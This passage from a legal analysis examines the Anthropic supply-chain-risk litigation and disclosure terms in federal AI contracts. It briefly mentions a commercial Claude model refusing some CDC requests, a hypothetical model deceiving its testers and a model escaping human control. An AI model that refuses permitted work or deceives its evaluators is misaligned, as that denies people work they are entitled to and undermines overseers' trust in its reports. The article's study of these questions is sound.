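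This gap matters less when a bidder objects to a disclosure condition itself, because the bidder can rely on the unconstitutional-conditions cases, such as *Speiser*, which protected people applying for a benefit. The bidder would need *Umbehr* to cover newcomers if it claimed instead that an agency had rejected it for past criticism.

### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The first major test of these rules for an AI company came in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had supplied US defense and intelligence agencies since 2024. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed in detail.

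In the fall of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials by email that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably. He wrote that the company based its proposals on its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

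On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put the clause into every contract for AI services, not just Anthropic's. Amodei published an essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the negotiations. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering essential supplies, to make it provide the model without restrictions.

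Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. On March 3 he signed the formal determination that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, relying on two statutes.

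Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. The first rests on Section 3252 of Title 10, which lets the Secretary exclude suppliers from national security systems. The company contested it in San Francisco, together with the two social media orders. The second rests on Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security, which sends all challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Both statutes require officials to find, before acting, that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

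### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on August 27. The government had argued that contract negotiations involve no protected speech. Lin pointed out that *Janus* treated bargaining over public employees' pay as a subject of great public concern. She also cited *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a New York regulator who had pressed insurers to stop dealing with the NRA.

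The strongest evidence of retaliation was the government's own basis for the designation, a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He cited Anthropic's terms, an alleged demand for a say in military operations, and an executive's question about how the Department had used Claude in one operation. He also wrote that the risk had grown because the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin considered this direct evidence that officials were punishing public criticism.

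The government then had to prove that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly. Lin gave three reasons why it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the Department granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the talks became public. And the government's lawyers now said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what its contract allowed, so accepting the clause would not have removed the supposed danger.

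Lin held that Pickering balancing did not apply. The test gives the government extra deference for decisions it makes as a customer, such as ending a contract or declining to award one. A permanent ban by every agency, along with an order to private companies to stop trading with Anthropic, went far beyond such decisions. Lin also thought officials were trying to deter other AI companies by making a public example of Anthropic, which she considered a way of regulating an industry. She called this an exercise of sovereign power, meaning the power a government has over everyone and not just its suppliers. The government's lawyer had conceded that the test doesn't cover actions beyond keeping or ending contracts.

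In case a higher court disagrees, Lin also applied Pickering balancing and reached the same result. A ban covering agencies with no role in national security did nothing to prevent the sabotage the Department said it feared. Officials had also not acted as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national defense, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The government had since been discussing work with the company on its newer Mythos model.

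The alternative holding is probably more useful to other vendors, because few will face anything as sweeping as the two social media orders. Lin could treat the measures as acts of a sovereign partly because the government agreed that she should consider them together. An order that only excluded a company from one department's contracts would look much more like a customer's decision.

The judgment leaves agencies free to change suppliers. Lin wrote that the Department may "select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March injunction had not required it to use Claude. In its account of the other case's oral argument, *D.C. Circuit Review* on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment likewise contrasts the Department's actions with simply winding down the relationship. But a decision to change suppliers can also be retaliation. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit applied Pickering balancing to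 a California school district that had stopped taking pupils to a farm after its owner posted offensive tweets.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks after Lin's judgment, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against Anthropic in its other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under section 4713.

Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's passage on free speech. Katsas applied much the same three-part retaliation test as Judge Bates had in the Jenner case, and found that Anthropic met the first two parts because the First Amendment "squarely protects" its advocacy on AI safety and exclusion was plainly adverse. The claim failed only on causation, because the Department had acted after Anthropic refused a term that the Department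 considered essential to national security.

Katsas relied mainly on timing. Anthropic had called for limits on AI since its founding, and the Department had still given it a large contract. Officials kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay and acted only when the talks failed. Katsas wrote that rhetoric like Hegseth's insults is seldom a sound basis for judging whether government action is lawful, and that Hegseth's post was in any case about access to the models.

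| | California judgment | D.C. Circuit ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Two social media orders and the section 3252 designation | The section 4713 exclusion |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
| Main cause of the measures | Public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
| Free speech claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |
| Due process claim | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost |

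The courts drew opposite conclusions about Hegseth's motive from largely the same events, and the differences between the statutes explain only part of that disagreement. The statutes define a supply-chain risk differently, but neither definition establishes why Hegseth acted, and both designations came from the same determination.

The timing is weaker evidence than Katsas suggested. Anthropic's restrictions were as old as its advocacy, and the Department had tolerated both. Then, in February, the company rejected an ultimatum in a public statement. Because the refusal and the public speech came together, the dates alone cannot show which provoked the response. Hegseth's threat on February 24 supports Katsas because it depended on whether Anthropic accepted the clause, while Michael's memo supports Lin because it names hostile press coverage as a reason. On balance, there is strong evidence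 that speech played some part. It is harder to tell whether the Department would have excluded a company that refused without speaking publicly. It might well have stopped buying Claude, but it is hard to believe that it would also have forbidden contractors, such as a caterer, to use Claude for tasks like invoicing.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented without deciding the free speech claim, because she concluded that the statute did not authorize the exclusion. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary by a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean little more than skillfully operate or control. The majority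 asked "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Henderson thought that Congress was concerned with "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Department finds unreasonable.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On November 20, when the petition was apparently still undecided, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*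 (2026) that the full court would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### Whether refusing a term is speech

The legal scholar Michael Dorf anticipated much of this disagreement in March, in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), on the blog Dorf on Law. He argued that a company that won't let its product be used for something it considers wrong is trying to avoid complicity, and that punishing it for that refusal is not, by itself, punishing speech. *FAIR*, the military recruiters case, supports this view.

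Dorf did not conclude that Anthropic should lose. He called Trump's and Hegseth's insults "essentially admissions" that the company's opinions were part of what annoyed them. Under Lin's ruling, the company's explanations of its refusal, to officials and to the public, are speech even if the refusal is not. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* makes a similar point about her March opinion, which emphasized that AI safety is a subject of public debate and that Anthropic had taken its disagreement public. Neither court held that refusing the "all lawful uses" clause was itself protected speech, but they differed over whether the government was reacting to the refusal or to the criticism.

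A disclosure condition would change this argument. A company that rejects a clause requiring a public risk assessment is refusing to speak, rather than refusing to let the military use its model in some way, so Dorf's distinction between conduct and speech doesn't help the agency. The agency also can't simply answer, as Katsas did, that the company lost the business for rejecting an essential term, because the aid groups in the 2013 pledge case had also rejected a term that the government wanted, and they won. Katsas was deciding whether the Department had retaliated, not whether a term can violate the First Amendment by compelling speech.

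If a developer refuses to report test results for a model that an agency wants to buy, the agency can very probably buy a different one, which is consistent with both rulings. The agency's legal position would be much weaker if it also tried to cut the developer off from every other agency or from its private customers. Section 4713 seems poorly suited to such a case, even on the majority's broad reading, because withholding test results does not manipulate how a product works. An agency might reply that it cannot tell whether the model will perform as intended without the results, and the D.C. Circuit counted that kind of uncertainty against Anthropic.

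### When candor counts against the seller

Anthropic told the Pentagon what its models could not do reliably and which tasks they would refuse. A buyer concerned about safety would want to know most of this, but some of it later helped the government's case. The D.C. Circuit began its analysis with the company's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. To describe the training, the court quoted Amodei and another Anthropic founder, Jared Kaplan, on the values the company tries to instill. It also noted that the restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks.

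Lin gave a milder account of one such episode. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record showed that the agency was unhappy with the result. According to an email sent during the contract talks, the issue was almost resolved. The government's lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly as a reason to distrust the company.

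Officials can also use general warnings about AI against a seller. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers at a July 30 hearing described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". Lin answered in her judgment that this is true of every such model, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than the others. A developer that openly says how little anyone understands its models still gives officials an argument against it that a quieter rival does not.

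The Department's main stated fear was that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that a deployed model doesn't change, that Anthropic has no access to it, and that the Department tests every new version before using it. Lin thought officials could have cleared up this mistake by giving Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before they acted. But the D.C. Circuit found the notice and the later opportunity to respond adequate under section 4713.

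An agency that learns of a weakness and buys another product is using the information as intended, and the First Amendment doesn't guarantee a candid seller the sale. The amendment does limit an agency's power to punish a seller for being candid, but that protection may be weakest for the reports that agencies most want. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect statements that public employees make as part of their official duties. The case involved a prosecutor who said he was punished for writing an internal memo that questioned a search warrant. If courts apply that rule to contractors, a developer could sue on free speech grounds over retaliation for an essay on AI risk, but not for a frank test report that its contract required. The agency can demand the report because writing it is part of the job, and for the same reason the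 developer would have no free speech claim if the agency punished it for the contents.

The threat extends beyond Anthropic. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Lin that the measures would discourage professional debate about catastrophic misuse, and trade associations said that their members feared similar treatment. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised such concerns suggests that a seller who volunteers bad news is at a commercial disadvantage to sellers who don't. A clause requiring every bidder to report the same tests would reduce that disadvantage. It would also make retaliation harder to hide, because if an agency dropped one developer over a poor result, it would have the other bidders' results on file for comparison.

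## Disclosure terms in government AI contracts

The federal government already uses contract terms that require AI vendors to disclose information. Officials wrote most of these terms to keep politically biased chatbots out of government, so any safety information they produce is largely a by-product. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for agency purchases of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool, and its developer must not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless a user asks for them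 or can readily see them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a White House office, instructs agencies on spending and purchasing. In a memorandum dated December 11, 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, ordered agencies to write the two principles into every new LLM contract and to obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies. Lawyers usually cite the memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, as M-26-04.

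### The documents agencies must request

When an agency invites vendors to offer an LLM, it must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a system card, or a similar card for the model or its data
- guidance for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

Large developers generally publish the first three for their commercial customers, so an agency learns little from this list that it could not find online. The card is the only item likely to contain much safety information, and M-26-04 does not specify which tests it must cover. An agency will receive the results of biology and hacking tests if the developer reports them in its system cards, but a developer that leaves them out has probably still met the requirement.

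An agency may request more, depending on how it plans to use the model. Vought listed twelve further items, including the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, such as comparing a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics. Agencies can also request the system prompts (standing instructions that steer a model's answers), the types of output that safety filters block, details of red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) aimed at bias, and benchmark scores for honesty and accuracy. They can ask about any training outside the United States, and whether the developer changed the model to comply with rules from any government other than the federal one, which would include California and the European Union.

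Under M-26-04, these further requests should be directly relevant to the two principles, so a contracting officer would struggle to justify asking whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. However, a footnote lets agencies use the information they do receive to compare bids more broadly, if the call for bids includes suitable criteria. An agency could therefore give credit to a developer whose system card describes thorough tests for dangerous capabilities.

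Vought advised agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who obtains a full set can run a copy of the model. An agency rarely needs them to buy a chatbot subscription, and holding them would make it a target for thieves. Agencies probably lose little safety information by following this advice, because most safety tests only require someone to give the model questions or tasks. Some research needs deeper access, for example to study a model's internal workings, and agencies have some room to ask for it because the advice applies only "where practicable".

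Agencies should also state in each contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. This lets an agency terminate the contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The statement also strengthens a fraud claim, as with the anti-discrimination certifications of 2025.

M-26-04 expires on December 11, 2027, unless the OMB director decides otherwise. Until then, agencies should add its terms to existing LLM contracts where practicable, and before extending any of them. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the terms there too. Agencies also don't have to apply them to models they acquire under a free open-source license, or to AI that a contractor uses for its own paperwork.

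### The Energy Department's clause

On May 8, 2026, the Department of Energy sent its contracting officers a clause to insert in contracts for AI systems. The letter containing the clause, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), implements M-26-04 but goes beyond it in several places.

The vendor must supply the basic documents at no extra cost for as long as the contract lasts. They must cover the system's known risks and limitations. The vendor must also document failure modes, including subjects on which the system's answers are less reliable. It must give advance notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data, content moderation or safety policies that are reasonably likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of outputs the government uses. On request, it must describe its system prompts, its safety policies,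 its red teaming before release and its monitoring afterward.

That last duty is the most useful one for safety. Vought's list mentioned red teaming only as a check for bias, while the department's clause covers "pre-deployment red-teaming and adversarial testing" of any kind. A vendor that had tested whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon would apparently have to describe the test if the department asked. But the vendor only has to provide information "sufficient to describe" the testing, which may not include the results. The clause is firmer on bias and accuracy, where the vendor must check its compliance every year, keep records of both methods and outcomes, and provide them on request.

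A vendor that does not comply gets written notice and time to fix the problem. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the vendor's performance evaluation or end the contract. The letter has no expiry date, so the clause could outlast the memorandum it is based on.

The clause does not apply to management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run most of the national laboratories. The department explained that applying the policy to research was complex and promised further guidance. Many of the government's nuclear weapons experts work at those laboratories, so the exclusion leaves out some of the people best able to interpret a worrying test result.

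### Two drafts from the General Services Administration

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use to place orders, so a clause in those contracts can apply to many more vendors than one department's clause. GSA released its first draft of an AI clause on March 6, 2026, according to the law firm Venable's alert *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Another law firm, Burr & Forman, called the draft the most comprehensive attempt yet to define contractors' obligations when they use AI in federal work, in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026).

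GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft, gave a contractor 30 days after winning a contract to name every AI system it would use in the work. If the government asked, the contractor also had to provide documents on:

- how the system makes decisions
- its known biases, limitations and performance
- the methods used to test it for compliance with the neutrality and truth-seeking principles
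- anything else the agency needed to evaluate the system's performance and risks

The duty covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", even for the last item, which looks very broad, so a contractor did not have to run a new test because an official wanted one. Some lawyers overstated the draft's demands. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, for example, included training methods among the things a contractor had to disclose within 30 days, but that deadline applied only to the names of the systems and whether anyone had modified them to comply with certain outside rules.

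The March draft also required contractors to report a security incident within 72 hours. They had seven days to report a change that materially weakened a model's safety guardrails or increased its bias. The government could run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time.

GSA published a revised draft on June 17. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) recounts the heavy criticism of the March version for its scope, its ban on foreign AI components, its reliance on informal rulemaking and the unlimited license it gave the government. The license covered "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies, much like the term at the center of the Anthropic dispute. The June draft limited the license to the work described in the contract.

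The revision kept the main disclosure duties, with some changes. Unless the contract set a date, a contractor now had 120 days after starting work to name the LLMs it used and the companies that built, hosted and adapted them. It also had to certify within 30 days of the award whether a model had been configured to comply with foreign rules.

The biggest change for disclosure was a trade-secret exception in the June draft. It let contractors withhold proprietary source code, model weights and trade secrets from the government, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March draft had instead protected sensitive documents by barring the government from passing them on unless a law required it.

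Source code and weights are easy to identify, but "trade secrets" is a much vaguer category, roughly covering information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. A developer could plausibly include unpublished test results and the details of how it gets a model to refuse dangerous requests. An official who has not seen the document can hardly judge the claim. An agency could reduce the problem by requiring vendors to list each item they withhold and give a reason. xAI's trade-secret claim against California failed at the first stage because it lacked that kind of detail.

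### Reaching a developer that never signed

Agencies often buy AI from a reseller, a consulting firm or a software company that has built another company's model into its product. The developer has the test results but is not a party to the contract. In M-26-04, Vought acknowledged that what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

GSA's March draft made the contractor responsible for its "Service Provider", meaning any company outside the contract that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. The draft also placed several duties directly on the Service Provider, although a contract generally cannot bind a company that has not agreed to it. In practice, the contractor would have had to get the developer's cooperation or bear the consequences itself.

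The June draft relied on flow-down terms, which the main contractor must also impose on its suppliers. GSA wrote four companion clauses, one each for companies that develop a model, host it, adapt it for a particular use or deliver the finished product. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these clauses could reach companies that were not parties to the main contract. A contractor could show that it had complied either by passing the clauses on or by getting each supplier to sign a statement that the supplier had met the requirements.

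Contractors replied that neither method would work. Major developers sell on non-negotiable standard terms and don't write a separate compliance statement for each customer, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The coalition, which represents companies that sell commercial products to the government, argued that a firm using someone else's model cannot document the model's training or internal testing, and may learn about an update only from the developer's release notes. It wanted GSA to accept whatever documents the developer already offers customers.

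The contractors' description of the market is credible, since a small reseller has little power over a company like OpenAI or Google. But accepting standard commercial documents would give the government only what any business customer gets. The coalition also proposed that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading AI developers and publish a list of approved companies for contractors to choose from. This would be better for disclosure, because the government would be dealing with the companies that ran the tests. It would also have to negotiate with each company only once.

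The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade group, called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC 2026). A contractor can download such a model without contacting the developer, who then has no reason to sign anything. The public can test an open-weight model, though, so an agency depends less on the developer's account of what the model can do.

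The Energy Department's clause has a simpler flow-down rule that covers subcontractors at every tier. But in each subcontract, the contractor's representatives take the place of the government's contracting officer. A developer working as a subcontractor would therefore send its annual compliance summary to that contractor, and the department would have to get it from the contractor.

### What GSA adopted

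The comment period for the June draft closed on August 3. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the neutrality principles and to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). In late September, after receiving more than 75 comments, GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can use before completing formal rulemaking. The clause's effective date is October 19, 2026, but contracting officers could use it immediately and add it to existing contracts (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA still plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments.

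| | March draft | June draft | Clause issued in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, with exceptions | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature and handles government data |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for any "Service Provider" | Four flow-down clauses, based on the supplier's role | Flow-down to AI subcontractors that handle government data |
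| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to keep out "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | Contractor must ensure neutrality; the example is gone | Ban on partisan judgments is gone; "reasonable efforts" toward factual answers |
| Contractor's share of the cost of replacing a system after termination for cause | No cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer fills in | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

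A GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency wanted to reduce duplicate paperwork, clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more commercially workable. Many of the changes match industry requests. For instance, the coalition had complained that the June draft required notice within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence", however trivial. The adopted clause requires notice only of material violations, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

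The new flow-down rule follows a principle that Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had urged on GSA: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". This makes sense for the clause's main purpose of keeping government data secure, because a company that never touches the data can't leak it.

The flow-down rule is poorly suited to obtaining safety information because it may not cover the company that tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If a contractor runs a licensed model on its own servers and the developer never sees what officials type into it, the developer seems to fall outside the rule. The contractor must still use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, but a developer that handles no government data may not count as a subcontractor under the clause's definition.

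A contractor must still tell the government within seven days about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model less truthful or capable. The government also kept its right to run automated tests and may now suspend use of a model at any time.

### Military, state and local buyers

Congress came closer to addressing severe risk in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and to include that framework in its contracting rules. The framework must address threats such as insiders, poisoned training data, tampering and the theft of AI systems. These threats matter well beyond the military, because someone who steals an advanced model can remove its safeguards. But because the section mainly concerns how companies protect AI systems, the department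 would learn how well a developer guards its models and not necessarily what the models can do.

The First Amendment limits the contract terms that states and cities set as buyers, just as it limits federal terms. California's 2026 executive order on AI vendors, N-5-26, is therefore subject to the same case law on conditions as M-26-04, as well as to the Ninth Circuit's rulings on mandates.

Local governments have less bargaining power than the federal government and have tried to make up for it by using common forms. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José helped start in 2023, publishes a fact sheet for AI vendors to fill in. It covers the system's purpose, training and test data, performance, bias and robustness, and the conditions under which it works well or badly. A vendor can reuse its answers for many customers, and the form shows a small city without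 AI experts what to ask. It suits products such as a translation tool or a license-plate reader better than a frontier model, since a city's main concern is whether the product will work for its residents.

Requiring a fact sheet like this is also about as legally safe as a disclosure condition can be, because the vendor is providing facts about the product it is selling.

### Political bias and severe risk

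Most of the twelve further items on Vought's list concern accuracy, political bias or the tools that let an agency control a model's behavior. Only one mentions safety, and it concerns the kinds of output a model's filters block. None mentions weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping human control.

GSA's clause is mainly about data security. The drafts defined a reportable incident by reference to a federal cybersecurity law. A hacker stealing an agency's chat records would clearly count, but a developer finding that its model had deceived its testers probably would not, unless the deception also compromised a government system. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement complained that the drafts never explained what an AI-specific incident was. It wanted a separate definition so that contractors would know what to report, though the government would benefit from one even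 more.

A determined agency could still learn something about severe risk from these terms. System cards often cover it, the Energy Department can ask about red teaming in general, and GSA contractors must report weakened guardrails. The right to run tests may be more useful than any of these, because an agency with the necessary expertise could measure a model's hacking ability itself. But it would probably be testing the version it had bought, with the safeguards on. A developer's own tests of a version without safeguards are better evidence of what a thief could do with the model.

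All these terms also depend on a purchase. They don't require a developer to report on models it hasn't offered to the government, so they provide no warning about a dangerous model that the developer uses only internally.

### Why neutrality raises a different speech question

A disclosure term requires a developer to say something about its product, while a neutrality term governs the product's output. A neutrality term can be easier to defend, even though it looks more intrusive because it regulates opinions. An agency that buys a chatbot for its staff is paying for the answers, much as it pays a speechwriter for drafts, and it may insist on answers that don't favor a political party. Nobody has to profess a belief, and the developer can sell a different chatbot to other customers. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's answers are its developer's speech.

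Developers usually train one model for all their customers, but a neutrality term stays inside the funded program if it applies only to the government's copy, for instance through its system prompt. The Energy Department's clause is fairly safe on this point because it covers systems "provided under this Contract" and their default behavior. GSA's June draft was riskier because it barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through the choice of training data, among other methods. A developer that could comply only by retraining its main model would change what its private customers get, which starts to resemble the conditions the Supreme Court rejected in *League of Women Voters* and in the 2013 pledge case. A court would then want to know how much it costs to make a separate government version, and the burden is small if a new system prompt is enough.

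Viewpoint discrimination is another problem. A term that forbids favoring any party is neutral on paper, but GSA's March draft gave diversity, equity and inclusion as its only example of an ideological dogma, which suggested that officials were concerned about one side's opinions. *Finley* did not settle whether an agency may target a viewpoint that way. GSA removed the example in June, but the executive order's title refers to "woke AI", which would still help a developer argue that the government had a particular viewpoint in mind.

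Neutrality is also hard to measure. The coalition objected that there is no objective test for words like "neutral" and "nonpartisan", and that a contractor could owe money because an official disliked an answer. Baker Botts saw a tension between the March draft's neutrality and truthfulness requirements. An accurate answer about a contested subject, such as immigration and crime, may well strike someone as partisan. Compliance with a disclosure term is easier to check, because a developer can usually tell whether it has sent the agency a benchmark score.

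GSA's adopted clause avoids much of this by requiring only reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and M-26-04 still requires agencies to include both principles in their LLM contracts.

The two kinds of term overlap when an agency demands documents to check for neutrality. A bias-test score is a fact about the product, but a full account of which political answers a developer blocks, and why, is closer to the content-moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to let California require from X Corp. A federal buyer has a better reason to ask than California had, because its own staff will use the filtered product. That reason justifies asking about the filters on the model it is buying, but not about the developer's general opinions on which political speech is harmful.

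## Conditions on grants, public computing and federal land

Unlike a buyer, an agency that gives a grant usually receives no product, so it needs a different reason to ask for safety information. Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, an agency must use a procurement contract when it mainly wants something for the government's own benefit or use. When it mainly wants to support a public purpose, it uses a grant, or a cooperative agreement if its officials will be substantially involved in the work.

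An agency that mainly wants a safety report for its own use should buy the report. If it gives a grant instead, the grant's purpose is to support the funded program, and a disclosure condition is legally secure only if the information is part of that program.

If an agency gives a developer $5 million to study whether AI models deceive their testers, it can require the developer to report all the results, including embarrassing ones, because it is paying for them. It can probably also ask for the system card of the model used in the experiments, much as a physics funder can ask how a laboratory calibrated its instruments. It would struggle to justify asking for the biology test results of a model the project never used.

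Grant documents already have a place for information-sharing requirements. Under NIST's *Terms and conditions providing public access data and publications*, which cover Commerce Department awards, recipients must follow any data-sharing requirements in the funding announcement or their specific award conditions. The terms encourage recipients to publish their findings in journals, but also call for reasonable measures to protect confidential business information. An agency that expects a developer to publish its test results should therefore say so in the announcement.

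These conditions are legally strong but have limited reach. The largest developers fund their own research and have little need for a $5 million grant, so most of the information would come from universities, nonprofits and small companies.

### Public computing

Most AI researchers value computing time more than a small grant, and a government can attach conditions to either, as Congress did with internet subsidies for libraries. The main federal program is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation has run as a pilot since 2024. According to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the program gives researchers access to computers but no money for research, so applicants are expected to have other funding.

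Users of the NAIRR Pilot must work through an eligible organization physically based in the United States. Companies "may be eligible", according to a NAIRR Pilot presentation for prospective applicants. Proposals must be less than three pages long and are reviewed by at least two people. Users have 12 months to finish their work and must make their research products open, and the project's leader must file progress reports (NAIRR Pilot, 2025).

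All of these duties concern the project that uses the computers, so they raise little First Amendment difficulty. A frontier developer would still have good reasons not to apply. Making research products open could mean giving away a model that was very expensive to train. Private companies also contribute resources to the pilot, and every provider has a representative on the committee that matches projects to computers. Applicants can ask to be hidden from the private partners only if all the resources they request are government-funded.

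The pilot is also far too small for a frontier developer. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for a public computing system in California, puts NAIRR's capacity at roughly 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running that many chips takes about 7 or 8 megawatts. For federal support, the Trump administration defines an AI data center project as one that needs at least 100 megawatts.

Public computing could instead help a government learn about a developer's models from outside researchers. The NAIRR Task Force's plan, *NAIRR TF Final Report* (2023), listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the areas that the resource could support. An academic team with enough computing power can test an open-weight model for dangerous capabilities and publish what it finds. This doesn't compel the developer's speech, because the developer doesn't have to agree to anything or disclose anything. But outsiders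 can't test an unreleased model this way, and they can test a closed one only as far as the developer lets them.

California's version, CalCompute, doesn't exist yet. SB 53, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, calls for a public computing cluster to support AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable" (California Legislature's *CA SB53*). According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, the cluster would be a cloud platform that the state fully owns and hosts, within the University of California if possible. A 14-member consortium is supposed to design it and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The UC CalCompute Coalition says that as of May 2026 the consortium could not form because the legislature had not appropriated any money.

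The consortium's job includes proposing the terms of use for CalCompute, so California could still make disclosure a condition of using it. That condition would be a poor substitute for the state's duty to publish safety frameworks if a court struck the duty down, because the duty applies to the largest developers and CalCompute would mostly attract researchers and start-ups.

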